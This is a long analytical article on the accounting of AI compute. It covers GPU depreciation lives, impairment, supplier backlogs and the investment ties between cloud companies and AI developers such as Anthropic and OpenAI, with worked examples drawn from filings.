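Nebius and CoreWeave both rent out AI chips, but in 2025 Nebius expected its chips to last four years, while CoreWeave expected six. Annual depreciation on $10 billion of chips would therefore be $2.50 billion at Nebius and $1.67 billion at CoreWeave. Both estimates may be reasonable because, as Cooper points out, a useful life can depend on a company's own customers and replacement plans. But investors who compare the two companies' profits need to adjust for the difference.

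Amazon and Meta are harder to reconcile because they changed their estimates on the same day in opposite directions. Amazon shortened its estimate, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate after assessing its own equipment, and told investors in January 2025 to expect about $2.9 billion less depreciation that year.

Amazon and Meta also measured their stated effects differently. Amazon included equipment it bought during 2025. Meta included only equipment already in service at the end of 2024, according to the annual report wording that Hudson Labs reproduces. The longer life also reduced depreciation on equipment Meta bought in 2025, so the full benefit to its profit that year was larger than $2.59 billion.

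SpaceX shows why disclosing a range of useful lives doesn't help investors much. According to the company, its servers and networking equipment had cost $22.7 billion by the end of 2025, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Depreciating all of it over five years instead of six would add about $760 million to annual expenses, which is nearly 30% of the company's 2025 operating loss of $2.6 billion. Investors can't tell from the range how much equipment is at each end. The critical audit matter in PricewaterhouseCoopers' audit report concerned revenue from long contracts and didn't mention asset lives.

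### One year's difference at CoreWeave

Before CoreWeave listed, SEC staff asked it for more detail about its asset lives. The six-year estimate matters much more now, because on 31 March 2026 the company owned technology equipment that had cost $26.6 billion.

- Over six years: 26.6 / 6 ≈ $4.43 billion a year
- Over five years: 26.6 / 5 = $5.32 billion a year

Using a five-year life instead of six would add about $0.9 billion a year, or $220 million a quarter, to CoreWeave's depreciation expense. It would have increased the company's operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 from $144 million to roughly $366 million. In 2023, lengthening the life from five years to six reduced the expense by only $20 million.

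This estimate assumes that CoreWeave had always depreciated all the equipment over five years, with no residual value. It also applies the March total to the whole quarter, which makes the quarterly figure a little too high because some of the equipment probably arrived partway through. A real change could have a larger effect, because CoreWeave would have to catch up on past depreciation. If the equipment were one year old on average, CoreWeave would charge the remaining $22.2 billion over four years instead of five, and yearly depreciation would rise by about $1.1 billion.

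### Michael Burry's case against the longer lives

The best-known critic of these estimates is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis. On 10 November 2025, Burry wrote that the largest cloud and AI companies were understating depreciation by assuming unrealistically long lives. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to the Albany Advertiser's *Big Short investor Michael Burry accuses AI hyperscalers of artificially boosting earnings*. Some parts of his case are much stronger than others.

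Burry thinks companies shouldn't depreciate Nvidia's chips over longer periods, because Nvidia's product cycle is only two to three years. Nvidia does bring out new chips at least that often, but a new model doesn't make owners throw away the old one. In a memo to analysts later that month, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them for that long. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without making money. This is a fair reply, so the dispute depends more on how much rent the chips earn than on whether they still work.

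He also objects that all the companies lengthened their estimates while buying more of these chips than ever. This is broadly true of 2022 to 2025, and the changes nearly always raised profits. But Amazon had already shortened the life of some equipment ten months before Burry's post, and recorded about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early. Cooper cites this as an example of how an estimate that proves too long eventually affects a company's results, which gives managers some reason to be realistic.

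Burry used the shorter lives to calculate that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His assumption about lives is the weak point, but if it is right, the size of the figure is easy to defend. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts capital spending by the four largest buyers at about $230 billion in 2024, $380 billion in 2025 and $670 billion in 2026. About 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure is servers and network equipment, according to a note reproduced by the filings website edgar.tools. If the same share of all this spending goes on such equipment, and depreciation starts the year after purchase, moving from a six-year life to a four-year one would add about $159 billion of depreciation over those three years. A three-year life would add $271 billion. Neither figure includes anything bought after 2026, so Burry's total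 is probably too low if he is right about the lives.

The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* reports Burry's estimate that, by 2028, Oracle would overstate its profit by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%. These percentages also depend on forecasts of the companies' profits, because the same extra depreciation is a larger share of a smaller profit.

The accusation of fraud is the least convincing part of the criticism, because fraud requires an intent to deceive and these companies published each change in useful life, usually with its effect on profit. Cooper isn't persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable, but agrees that depreciation may be too low in the early years of AI equipment's use, which could be true even if no one lied.

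### Failure rates and the use of old chips

The evidence on physical wear is fairly good for the companies. Google retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, according to Zeoli. Microsoft's cloud had retired the newer V100 at eight years. Both kinds of chip still worked when they were retired. Nvidia had dropped the V100's generation from the latest version of its programming software in August 2025, so owners had reasons other than wear to retire it.

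The 9% annual failure rate that critics often cite for Nvidia's H100 is based on how often the chips interrupted a training run, not how often they had to be replaced. Meta used 16,384 H100s in the 54-day run and had 419 unexpected stoppages, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. Those 220 stoppages scale up to about nine a year for every hundred chips, but a restart fixes most memory errors without anyone replacing the chip.

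Zeoli prefers records from a US research computing centre, which replaced 0.36% of its A100 chips and 0.82% of its H100 chips a year. These rates are reassuring, but they are based on only six replacements. The centre had run the H100s for just 146 days, which is too short to show whether failures rise in the fifth or sixth year. Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, provides better evidence about age. It ran 27,756 V100s at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had one particular kind of serious memory error.

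Electron Economics' *The depreciation clock CoreWeave’s bulls aren’t running* gives a less optimistic estimate from a former CoreWeave engineer, who said heat from constant heavy use limits the chips to three to five years. The engineer may know things that published records leave out, but is anonymous and gave no failure data, so the larger samples deserve more weight. However, newer chips use more power and run in denser racks, so they could be less durable.

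Old chips also still have customers. In November 2025, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that all of the company's A100s were booked, and that when a contract for some H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after their launch. Even if CoreWeave bought those chips a couple of years after the launch, they would be about seven years old when the contract ends.

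### What rents and resale prices add

Chips lose earning power much faster than they wear out. The H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. By October 2025, a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, according to Zeoli. The contract price then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, although an investor who read Burry's post in November 2025 could reasonably have expected rents to keep falling. The price for immediate use was $2.75 in September. The A100's rent has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020, to between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, but running one costs about $0.40 an hour.

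Zeoli works out how much cash an H100 bought in late 2023 would earn, assuming it cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and that customers used it 70% of the time. He uses market rents for the first three years and assumes $2.35 an hour for the last three. The table compares straight-line depreciation with "sum of the years' digits", a method that charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on.

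| Year | Cash after running costs ($) | Straight-line charge ($) | Share of cash | Faster method ($) | Share of cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,500 | 6,667 | 21% | 11,429 | 35% |
| 2 | 17,800 | 6,667 | 37% | 9,524 | 54% |
| 3 | 14,700 | 6,667 | 45% | 7,619 | 52% |
| 4 | 12,000 | 6,667 | 56% | 5,714 | 48% |
| 5 | 12,000 | 6,667 | 56% | 3,810 | 32% |
| 6 | 12,000 | 6,667 | 56% | 1,905 | 16% |

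Half of the cash arrives in the first two years, but the straight-line method charges only a third of the cost in that time. Zeoli therefore thinks that six years is a reasonable life but that companies charge too little of the cost early on. On his own figures, the faster method charges far too little in the last two years if rents level off, so it doesn't follow the cash closely, although he believes it would. A company that rents out a chip at a fixed price for several years has level revenue, which suits the straight-line method until the contract ends.

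The timing matters more when a company is growing. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation equals 40% of the cash generated by a fleet of constant size, but 31% if the fleet grows by 50% a year, because more of its chips are new and earning their highest rents. Part of a growing company's margin will therefore disappear when its growth slows, even if every chip lasts six years.

The price a company paid for its chips also matters a lot. The 2023 H100 earned back its purchase price in about 17 months. A chip that cost the same but rented at $2.35 an hour would take more than three years, and at $1.70 it would take five. Rents from the early shortage are weak evidence of whether chips bought in 2026 will still be profitable in 2032.

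Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that resale prices swing with shortages and gluts. A specialised chip can also be worth much more to its owner than to any buyer. A low resale price is therefore a good reason to question a six-year life, but it doesn't prove that six years is too long.

The evidence supports a working life of six years or more for chips bought up to about 2023, but it is much weaker for the newest chips, which account for most of the chip spending now on balance sheets. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. A year earlier, he had said he didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation of chips. Both remarks are sensible, and a company worried about being stuck with one generation should buy its chips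 gradually.

### When a company has to write chips down

Depreciation follows a schedule, so a company also has to check for impairment when something suggests that it may not recover an asset's recorded value. A steep fall in rents could be such a sign. The US test has two steps:

1. The company adds up the cash it expects from using the assets and eventually selling them, without discounting it. If the total is at least the recorded value, the test ends there.
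2. If the total is lower, the company writes the assets down to fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay.

The first step can delay a write-down because it does not discount future cash. In October 2025, the H100 from the table was about two years old and had a recorded value of $26,667, and one-year contracts cost $1.70 an hour. If its owner had expected that rent to last, the chip would have brought in $31,886 over four more years and passed the test. At a 12% discount rate, the same cash was worth only $24,213, about $2,450 less than the recorded value.

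For a chip with no residual value, the first step checks whether its future rent covers straight-line depreciation and running costs. The H100 would pass at $1.49 an hour but fail at $1.48, and its owner would then have to write off about $6,600, a quarter of its recorded value. A company can therefore go a long time without reporting a write-off and then report a very large one.

International rules discount expected cash flows from the start, so they would normally have required a write-down at $1.70. That isn't obviously better, because rents recovered within five months and the loss would have looked unnecessary. Companies following international rules can reverse such a write-down later, but US companies can't reverse one on equipment they still use.

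Grouping can also hide a loss. Companies test assets together if their cash flows depend on each other. For example, an old cluster with a recorded value of $2 billion might be expected to bring in $1.5 billion, and a new one with a recorded value of $5 billion might be expected to bring in $8 billion. The old cluster would fail the test on its own, but the two would pass together because their expected cash of $9.5 billion exceeds their recorded value of $7 billion.

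If the company moves the same customers' work between the two clusters, it has a good reason to group them, because nobody can tell which one earned the money. SpaceX tests equipment at the lowest level where its cash flows are "largely independent". The chips it rents to Anthropic earn identifiable income, which might justify testing them separately. But SpaceX says it can take that capacity back for its own projects, which supports testing them with the rest of its AI business. A developer that uses all its chips to train and run its own models has an even stronger case for testing them in a large group, which makes a write-down less likely.

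### Effects on cash, loans and prices

Changing the estimated useful life of chips doesn't change how much cash a company has already spent on them. It usually doesn't change the company's US tax bill, because tax law sets its own depreciation schedules. The cash flow statement is therefore the best place to see how much a company is spending now. Amazon reported that its operating cash flow rose by 30% to $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left after buying property and equipment, fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion because those purchases grew so much.

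Depreciation expense follows spending on equipment with a delay. Depreciation and amortisation in Amazon's cloud business equalled 11% of sales in the first quarter of 2024, 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, based on figures from Hudson Labs. The business's operating margin was nearly 38% in the first quarters of both 2024 and 2026, though it fell to about 33% in the second quarter of 2025. Amazon has yet to record most of the cost of its newest equipment as an expense.

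Lower reported profit can later affect a company's cash through its loans. A covenant is a condition that a borrower has to keep meeting, and some covenants depend on profit. Suppose a company earns $4 billion before depreciation and interest, pays $1 billion of interest and owns the $10 billion of chips from the first example. If its lenders require operating profit of at least twice the interest, it meets the covenant with a six-year life, because its operating profit is $2.33 billion. With a four-year life, operating profit is $1.50 billion and the company breaks the covenant. Its lenders could then demand a higher interest rate or early repayment, even though the company has the same cash under either life.

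Many loan agreements avoid this by using profit before depreciation. Lenders who take chips as security also protect themselves with the repayment schedule, so they don't have to assume that a chip will last six years. Loans secured on GPUs usually have to be repaid over three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract, according to Zeoli. CoreWeave's lenders similarly rely on both chips and contracts.

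An owner that overestimates a chip's life may also charge customers too little. For the $40,000 H100, depreciation and running costs come to $1.49 an hour over six years or $2.57 over three, before interest and overheads. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, the owner makes a profit if the chip lasts six years and a loss if it lasts three. The owner won't know for certain how long the chip will last until years after signing the contract.

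### How companies that rent bear the same risk

Companies that rent chips pay for the chips' loss in value through their leases. An owner that buys $100 million of chips and wants an 8% return needs to charge $23.4 million a year for three years if it expects to sell the chips for $50 million afterwards. If it expects to sell them for only $20 million, it needs to charge $32.6 million a year. The renter pays 39% more because the owner expects the chips to lose value faster, even though the renter never chooses a useful life for them.

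A long fixed-price contract also leaves the tenant with much of the risk that rents will fall. A developer that agreed in 2023 to pay $4 an hour for three years would have been paying more than twice the market price by October 2025. Anthropic takes this risk with its five-year chip leases. It normally has to spread the cost over the lease term, so it can't improve its results by assuming the chips will last six years. It also can't hand the chips back when better ones come out.

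When a rental contract ends, the chips' owner bears the risk that they will be hard to rent again. Electron Economics argues that CoreWeave's largest customers pay it to take this risk. If CoreWeave depreciates a chip over six years, a third of the chip's cost is still on its balance sheet when a four-year contract ends, and it has to find someone to rent the chip for the last two years. SpaceX is even more exposed if Anthropic gives 90 days' notice to end its contract. Renewals can also be expensive for customers. A developer whose one-year contract ended in March 2026 would have paid 38% more to renew than one that renewed in October 2025.

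Guarantees can return the risk to a tenant that seemed to have avoided it. As of 31 March 2026, Meta might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever capacity the supplier can sell to other customers. Meta may have to buy very little if demand is strong, but if demand is weak and the supplier finds buyers for only a quarter of the capacity, Meta could have to pay for about $11 billion of it when it could probably rent similar chips elsewhere for less. Meta's guarantee on the value of its Hyperion campus works in much the same way.

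## Checking a prospectus against the filings of suppliers and investors

When an AI company signs a large compute contract with a publicly traded supplier, the contract will usually affect the supplier's accounts too. Investors can use those accounts to check the AI company's prospectus, or to learn about the company if it hasn't published one. By mid-July 2026, Anthropic had filed nothing the public could read, but capefearadvisors counted 999 SEC filings since January that mentioned it. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, and a few came from companies that had signed large contracts with Anthropic, such as TeraWulf and SpaceX.

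### How to match two sets of accounts

The first step is to list the AI company's suppliers, landlords, guarantors and investors. The prospectus will name many of them, and press releases can name others. The second step is to look in each one's filings for the item that should match the prospectus.

| In the AI company's accounts | In the other company's accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Purchase commitment | Remaining performance obligations (backlog) |
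| Lease not yet commenced | Landlord's description of the lease |
| Bills not yet paid | Money due from customers |
| Payment in advance | Deferred revenue |
| Debt or rent that another company backs | Guarantee, such as Broadcom's |
| Convertible notes and shares issued | Investments, with gains or losses on them |

The contract value and the supplier's backlog need to be for the same date. Microsoft announced its additional $250 billion contract with OpenAI on 28 October 2025, and the next day it reported a backlog of $392 billion from business customers. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, the results were for the quarter to 30 September, so the backlog didn't include the new contract. A reader who missed this would have calculated that the contract made up 64% of the backlog.

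The last step is to explain any remaining difference. The customer may report a maximum while the supplier counts only the part that neither side can cancel. The supplier may also treat part of the contract as a lease, which it reports separately from backlog.

Adding up several suppliers' backlogs can count the same compute twice. Suppose OpenAI orders $10 billion of capacity from Microsoft, which rents the machines from CoreWeave for $8 billion. The two suppliers would report $18 billion of backlog between them, although OpenAI has promised to pay only $10 billion.

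Even a rough match between a company's reported commitments and its known contracts can be useful. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had around $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute. The Microsoft contract and a contract with Oracle, which the *Wall Street Journal* put at about $300 billion in September 2025, would account for $550 billion. The remaining $115 billion is a plausible amount for OpenAI's other suppliers, which include Amazon. If the known contracts had come to only $200 billion, the gap would have needed more explanation.

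### Why a contract can be hard to find

Companies that deal with Anthropic differ in how they disclose their contracts with it. TeraWulf named Anthropic as the tenant in its filing about the Kentucky lease. Google included its cloud contract with Anthropic in a total without naming the customer. CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic in April 2026, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but capefearadvisors found no mention of Anthropic in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings for the year to mid-July.

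Much of this variation comes from materiality, which depends on the reporting company's size. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but they don't require it to name the customer. A contract that hasn't started produces no revenue, so even a very large one can fall outside that rule.

Anthropic's prospectus puts the minimum value of its compute contract with Amazon at $110 billion. Amazon's filings don't give the contract's value. They name Anthropic when reporting Amazon's investment, but refer to the compute deal only as an "amended commercial arrangement".

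CoreWeave's omission is harder to justify by size, because the $6.8 billion contract is about 7% of its March backlog. CoreWeave may have decided that the contract wasn't material, or the customer may have wanted confidentiality in formal filings, though that would be odd after a press release.

### How much backlog comes from two customers

Backlog generally leaves out usage above any minimum and capacity that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, but it includes services that the customer has paid for and not yet received.

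Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion at the end of September 2026 in its *FY27 Q1* earnings release, up 73% from a year earlier. It had said that OpenAI made up about 45% of the $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025. The other shares in this table are estimates based on the size of known contracts, and the dates differ.

| Supplier | Backlog ($ billion) | Date | Share from OpenAI or Anthropic |
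| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 677 | September 2026 | OpenAI, probably a third to two-fifths |
| Oracle | 523 | November 2025 | OpenAI, about 57% if the reported $300 billion is right |
| Google's cloud | 462.3 | March 2026 | Anthropic, perhaps a quarter or more |
| Amazon's cloud | 244 | December 2025 | OpenAI, about 16% |
| CoreWeave | 98.8 | March 2026 | OpenAI, up to 23% |

The Amazon figure is now badly out of date, because Anthropic's $110 billion contract began in May 2026. Google's share is also uncertain. Anthropic's minimum of $114.5 billion in the October filing would be a quarter of the March backlog, but that minimum covers a period starting in April, and Google also sells chips for Anthropic's use.

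Shortly before CRN Asia's article appeared in October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, answered a question about customer concentration by saying that the backlog covered "customers of all sizes". That was probably true, but one customer would soon account for nearly half of the backlog.

A supplier can count a contract in its backlog only if it considers payment probable when the contract begins, and it doesn't later reduce the backlog to reflect the chance of default. If Oracle's contract with OpenAI runs for five years, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported, OpenAI has to pay an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion. The contract could still work out well if OpenAI keeps growing quickly, but Oracle's backlog depends on OpenAI's ability to sell its products or raise money.

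Unpaid bills can give an earlier warning. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of its revenue. Over the same three months, the amount OpenAI owed Microsoft rose from $6.0 billion to $7.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026), an AI-assisted German article. OpenAI therefore paid roughly $8.8 billion in cash, and its unpaid bills equalled about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. That isn't alarming for a large customer whose orders are growing, but it would be if the unpaid amount kept rising after the orders stopped.

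### CoreWeave's largest customers and their prepayments

CoreWeave's largest customer provided 45% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 72% a year earlier. The second-largest provided 20% in the 2026 quarter. CoreWeave expects to recognize 36% of its backlog as revenue within two years, 39% in the two years after that and the rest by the end of the seventh year.

Some customers pay CoreWeave in advance, and it records those payments as revenue only when it delivers the compute. This deferred revenue was $7.5 billion in March 2026. If all of it belongs to contracts in the $98.8 billion backlog, customers still have about $91.3 billion to pay.

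Cape Fear Advisors compared the growth in prepayments with CoreWeave's operating cash flow.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cash flow | 1,833 | 2,749 | 3,058 | 7,640 |
| Growth in prepayments | 1,986 | 2,049 | 4,174 | 8,209 |
| Cash flow without that growth | −153 | 700 | −1,116 | −569 |

Over three years, the growth in customer prepayments exceeded CoreWeave's total cash from operations. If customers stop increasing their prepayments, CoreWeave will have to borrow more or collect more from current work.

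The comparison is a little harsh, because it removes the cash that customers paid early but makes no adjustment for those that paid late. Customers owed CoreWeave about $3.2 billion at the end of 2025. It collected roughly $1.0 billion of that, on balance, in the next quarter, when its operating cash flow was $2.98 billion and prepayments added only $575 million. (It also paid its own suppliers more slowly.)

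Prepayments make backlog safer, since a customer can't default on a bill it has already paid. But the customer now depends on CoreWeave, which has spent much of the money on chips. In early 2026, CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion from deferred revenue to a short-term item called "customer liabilities" and didn't explain why. If CoreWeave owes refunds, a customer's accounts might include a matching amount due from a supplier.

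### A $10 billion loop

Some suppliers also invest in their customers. In an invented example, a cloud company called Alder pays $10 billion for a tenth of Birch, an AI developer. Birch agrees to buy $10 billion of compute from Alder, paying in equal installments over four years, and has no other income or expenses. Delivering the compute costs Alder $1.5 billion a year in cash. At the end of the first year, another investor buys a few Birch shares at twice the price Alder paid, so Alder doubles the recorded value of its stake.

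| $ billion, since the start | First day | End of year 1 | End of year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in Alder's cash | −10 | −9 | −6 |
| Alder's revenue from Birch | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Alder's profit, including the gain on shares | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Recorded value of Alder's Birch shares | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Alder's backlog from Birch | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Birch's cash | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Birch's compute expense | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

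Alder has reported $14 billion of profit but has $6 billion less cash than it started with. Whether it has done well depends on its shares in Birch, which may be worth $20 billion or more if Birch has developed a model that people will pay for. If Birch fails, Alder writes off the shares and its overall loss is $6 billion, the amount it spent on running the machines.

Alder's accounts look the same in both cases until the write-off. To tell the cases apart, an investor has to find out how much money Birch gets from customers who aren't also its suppliers or shareholders.

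### Real purchases and revenue without substance

US revenue rules address part of this problem. A contract must have commercial substance, meaning the seller expects it to change the risk, timing or amount of its future cash flows. A seller that pays its own customer must normally subtract the payment from revenue, unless it gets something of equal value in return. If Alder paid $10 billion for Birch shares worth $7 billion, the extra $3 billion would in effect be a discount, and Alder should report $7 billion of revenue over the four years.

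That rule is hard to apply when nobody else trades the shares. Alder can more easily defend its price if independent investors paid it too in the same funding round.

Around 2001, the telecoms company Qwest and some of its competitors sold each other similar amounts of fibre-optic capacity, often without much need for it. Qwest recorded its sales as revenue at once but could spread the cost of its purchases over many years. It later reversed much of that revenue, and in 2004 it paid $250 million to settle fraud charges from the SEC without admitting them.

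Buying compute with a supplier's money is still a real purchase if the developer needs the compute and uses it. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity in 2026, so it is unlikely to have ordered machines just to increase Amazon's sales. Amazon's investment may still have affected which supplier Anthropic chose and how much it agreed to pay.

### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon's filings are the best-documented real case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, with $8 billion in convertible notes and $10 billion in nonvoting preferred stock bought that spring. Another $15 billion remained available under a financing facility. A reader who checked only Amazon's March accounts would have missed more than half of the investment.

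The investment and the orders are connected. Smalera notes that Anthropic made its ten-year commitment to Amazon's cloud in the same agreement that brought in the new money. But even if Amazon invests the remaining $15 billion, its total investment of $33 billion will be only 30% of the $110 billion Anthropic must spend with Amazon. The rest must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, so this arrangement is very different from the closed loop between Alder and Birch.

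The $15 billion facility won't help much in a crisis. capefearadvisors reports that it expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, or around May 2029, in the middle of the period when Anthropic's committed payments are highest. At the average rate for those years, the full amount would cover less than two months of payments.

Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7% after the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Those shares generally carry no votes, but a supplier with a large contract can influence a customer in other ways.

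### How one valuation produces a gain and a loss

Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Of this, $12.3 billion came from raising the recorded value of its holdings after Anthropic's latest funding round, and the remaining $4.5 billion presumably came from notes that had converted into shares. Amazon received no cash from either.

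While Anthropic was private, Amazon could keep its Anthropic preferred stock at cost and adjust the value only when someone paid a different price for similar shares, so it recorded gains in large jumps. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, Amazon will probably have to value its stake at the market price each quarter. The stake was worth around $220 billion at the offering price, so a 10% fall from that price would reduce Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $22 billion.

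The company that issued the notes can have the opposite result, because it may have to record their rise in value as an expense. When the notes convert, the liability becomes equity and the company never pays it in cash. A later rise in the share price causes no further loss.

This happened on a huge scale at Anthropic, but reports of a charge of roughly $80 billion should be read carefully. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives $80.7 billion as the net loss for the first half of 2026. The charges were $72.4 billion for revaluing notes and similar instruments and $8.8 billion for agreements to issue notes. Together they slightly exceed the net loss, presumably because Anthropic also earned interest on its cash.

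Something similar happened in 2025. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus showed a $42 billion loss, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. Mowshowitz argues that investors should disregard the 2026 loss because the notes had in effect already converted. That is right for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but the loss measures a real cost to earlier shareholders, who gave noteholders a claim on shares that became worth far more than the money received for them.

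capefearadvisors describes Amazon's $12.3 billion gain as having a mirror entry in Anthropic's accounts. The two don't match dollar for dollar. Amazon's gain was mainly on preferred stock, whereas Anthropic's charge was on notes, derivatives and agreements to issue shares later. An investor who subtracts one from the other will find a difference that means very little.

### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

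OpenAI has not filed its accounts with the SEC, so for now the leaked 2025 statements are the best guide to its finances. They are audited, but Section 11 doesn't cover them, because OpenAI hasn't used them to sell shares to the public.

| OpenAI in 2025 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Total operating costs | About 34 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Net loss | 60.4 |

OpenAI's net loss was about $39.5 billion larger than its operating loss. capefearadvisors attributes the difference to revaluing convertible and preferred instruments, as at Anthropic. The operating loss measures the business better, and even that loss was larger than OpenAI's revenue.

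About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs (roughly $17 billion) went to Microsoft. Purchases by investors made up a modest share of OpenAI's sales. Microsoft provided $303 million of revenue and SoftBank provided $867 million, together about 9% of the total.

Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in its financial year to June 2026, as dasTECHNO notes. This is consistent with the $17 billion, because the two twelve-month periods overlap by only six months and OpenAI was growing. Microsoft's figure also includes a share of OpenAI's revenue.

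Outsiders could once roughly estimate OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft uses the equity method, under which an investor with significant influence over a company records its share of that company's profit or loss. Its investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Parameter reports that Microsoft's stake was 27%, and dividing the charge by that share suggests that OpenAI lost about $11 billion in the quarter. The estimate is imprecise because the charge is after tax and the size of Microsoft's stake had just changed.

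A year later, OpenAI added $207 million to Microsoft's net income. An investor using this method can also record a gain when the other company sells new shares at a high price, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI had become profitable. The change from the previous year also raised the growth in Microsoft's net income, which was 32% with the effect of OpenAI and 18% without it.

### Shared interests and shared failures

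A good argument for these investments is that a supplier that owns part of its customer has more reason to deliver on time and to offer easier terms in a bad year. The developer also gets money from a company that understands its technology, and because the money buys shares, the developer doesn't have to repay it on a fixed date. Amazon links some of its funding to the compute it delivers, so the money becomes available at about the time the developer has to pay for that compute.

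Because of the same ties, one AI company's failure would hurt a supplier in several ways. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could lose a tenth of its revenue, billions in unpaid bills, a large part of its backlog and the value of its stake in OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. Anthropic's sales through cloud companies' marketplaces grew from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, so a dispute with one supplier could also interrupt Anthropic's income.

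Microsoft could absorb a large loss. Its operating income was $45.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times what OpenAI owed it. CoreWeave is much more exposed because it borrows heavily against its contracts, and Oracle has committed a larger share of its backlog to OpenAI than Microsoft has. I expect a failure would do the most damage to companies like CoreWeave and Oracle, and to their lenders, before it seriously threatened the largest cloud companies.

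Shareholders can also be exposed to the same risk through several investments. Destiny Tech100, a listed investment fund, had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic in 2026 through a separate vehicle. Someone who held that fund along with Amazon and Google shares owned three investments that could all fall on bad news from Anthropic.

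## How investors and courts have responded to the disclosures

Comparing a prospectus with the filings of suppliers and investors takes days, and most shareholders will never do it. That may not matter if enough professional investors do, because everyone else then buys at prices that reflect what the professionals found. Disclosure should also let investors compare companies, make managers think harder about contracts they will have to publish, and give investors grounds to sue if a company misleads them.

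Each purpose of disclosure has to be tested with different evidence. If disclosure informs prices, a company's share price should move when it reveals something new about its commitments. If disclosure helps investors compare companies, careful readers of the same filing should reach similar totals, but readers of Anthropic's filing in October 2026 did not. If managers are paying attention, contract terms should improve after investors object. Courts should let serious claims proceed and dismiss weak ones.

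### Studies of prospectuses and risk factors

In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010), Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg compared the wording of prospectuses for about 2,000 US offerings from 1996 to 2005 with that of other recent prospectuses and earlier ones from the same industry. They treated content they could predict from those other prospectuses as standard, and the rest as informative. More informative content was associated with more accurate offer prices and smaller first-day rises in the share price, while more standard content was associated with the opposite.

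A general warning about "significant capital needs" would count as standard content, while a description of a contract's minimum payments and exit dates would mostly count as informative. But the method measures how unusual the words are, not whether they are true. Good underwriters may also write better prospectuses and set better prices, in which case the writing isn't the cause of the better pricing.

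A company raises less money if it sells its shares too cheaply. Anthropic sold about 956 million of its own shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. At the closing price, it would have raised another $13.6 billion, enough to cover more than two months of its committed payments in the first year.

In *IPO First-Day Returns, Offer Price Revisions, Volatility, and Form S-1 Language* (2013), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald counted vague words such as "may", "depends" and "approximately" in the S-1s of 1,887 companies that listed between 1997 and 2010. Companies that used more of these words had larger first-day rises, bigger changes to the offer price and more volatile shares afterwards. The vague wording may have made the companies harder to value, or their businesses may have been more uncertain. A company would need many of these words to honestly describe a data-centre lease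 that depends on the landlord's financing.

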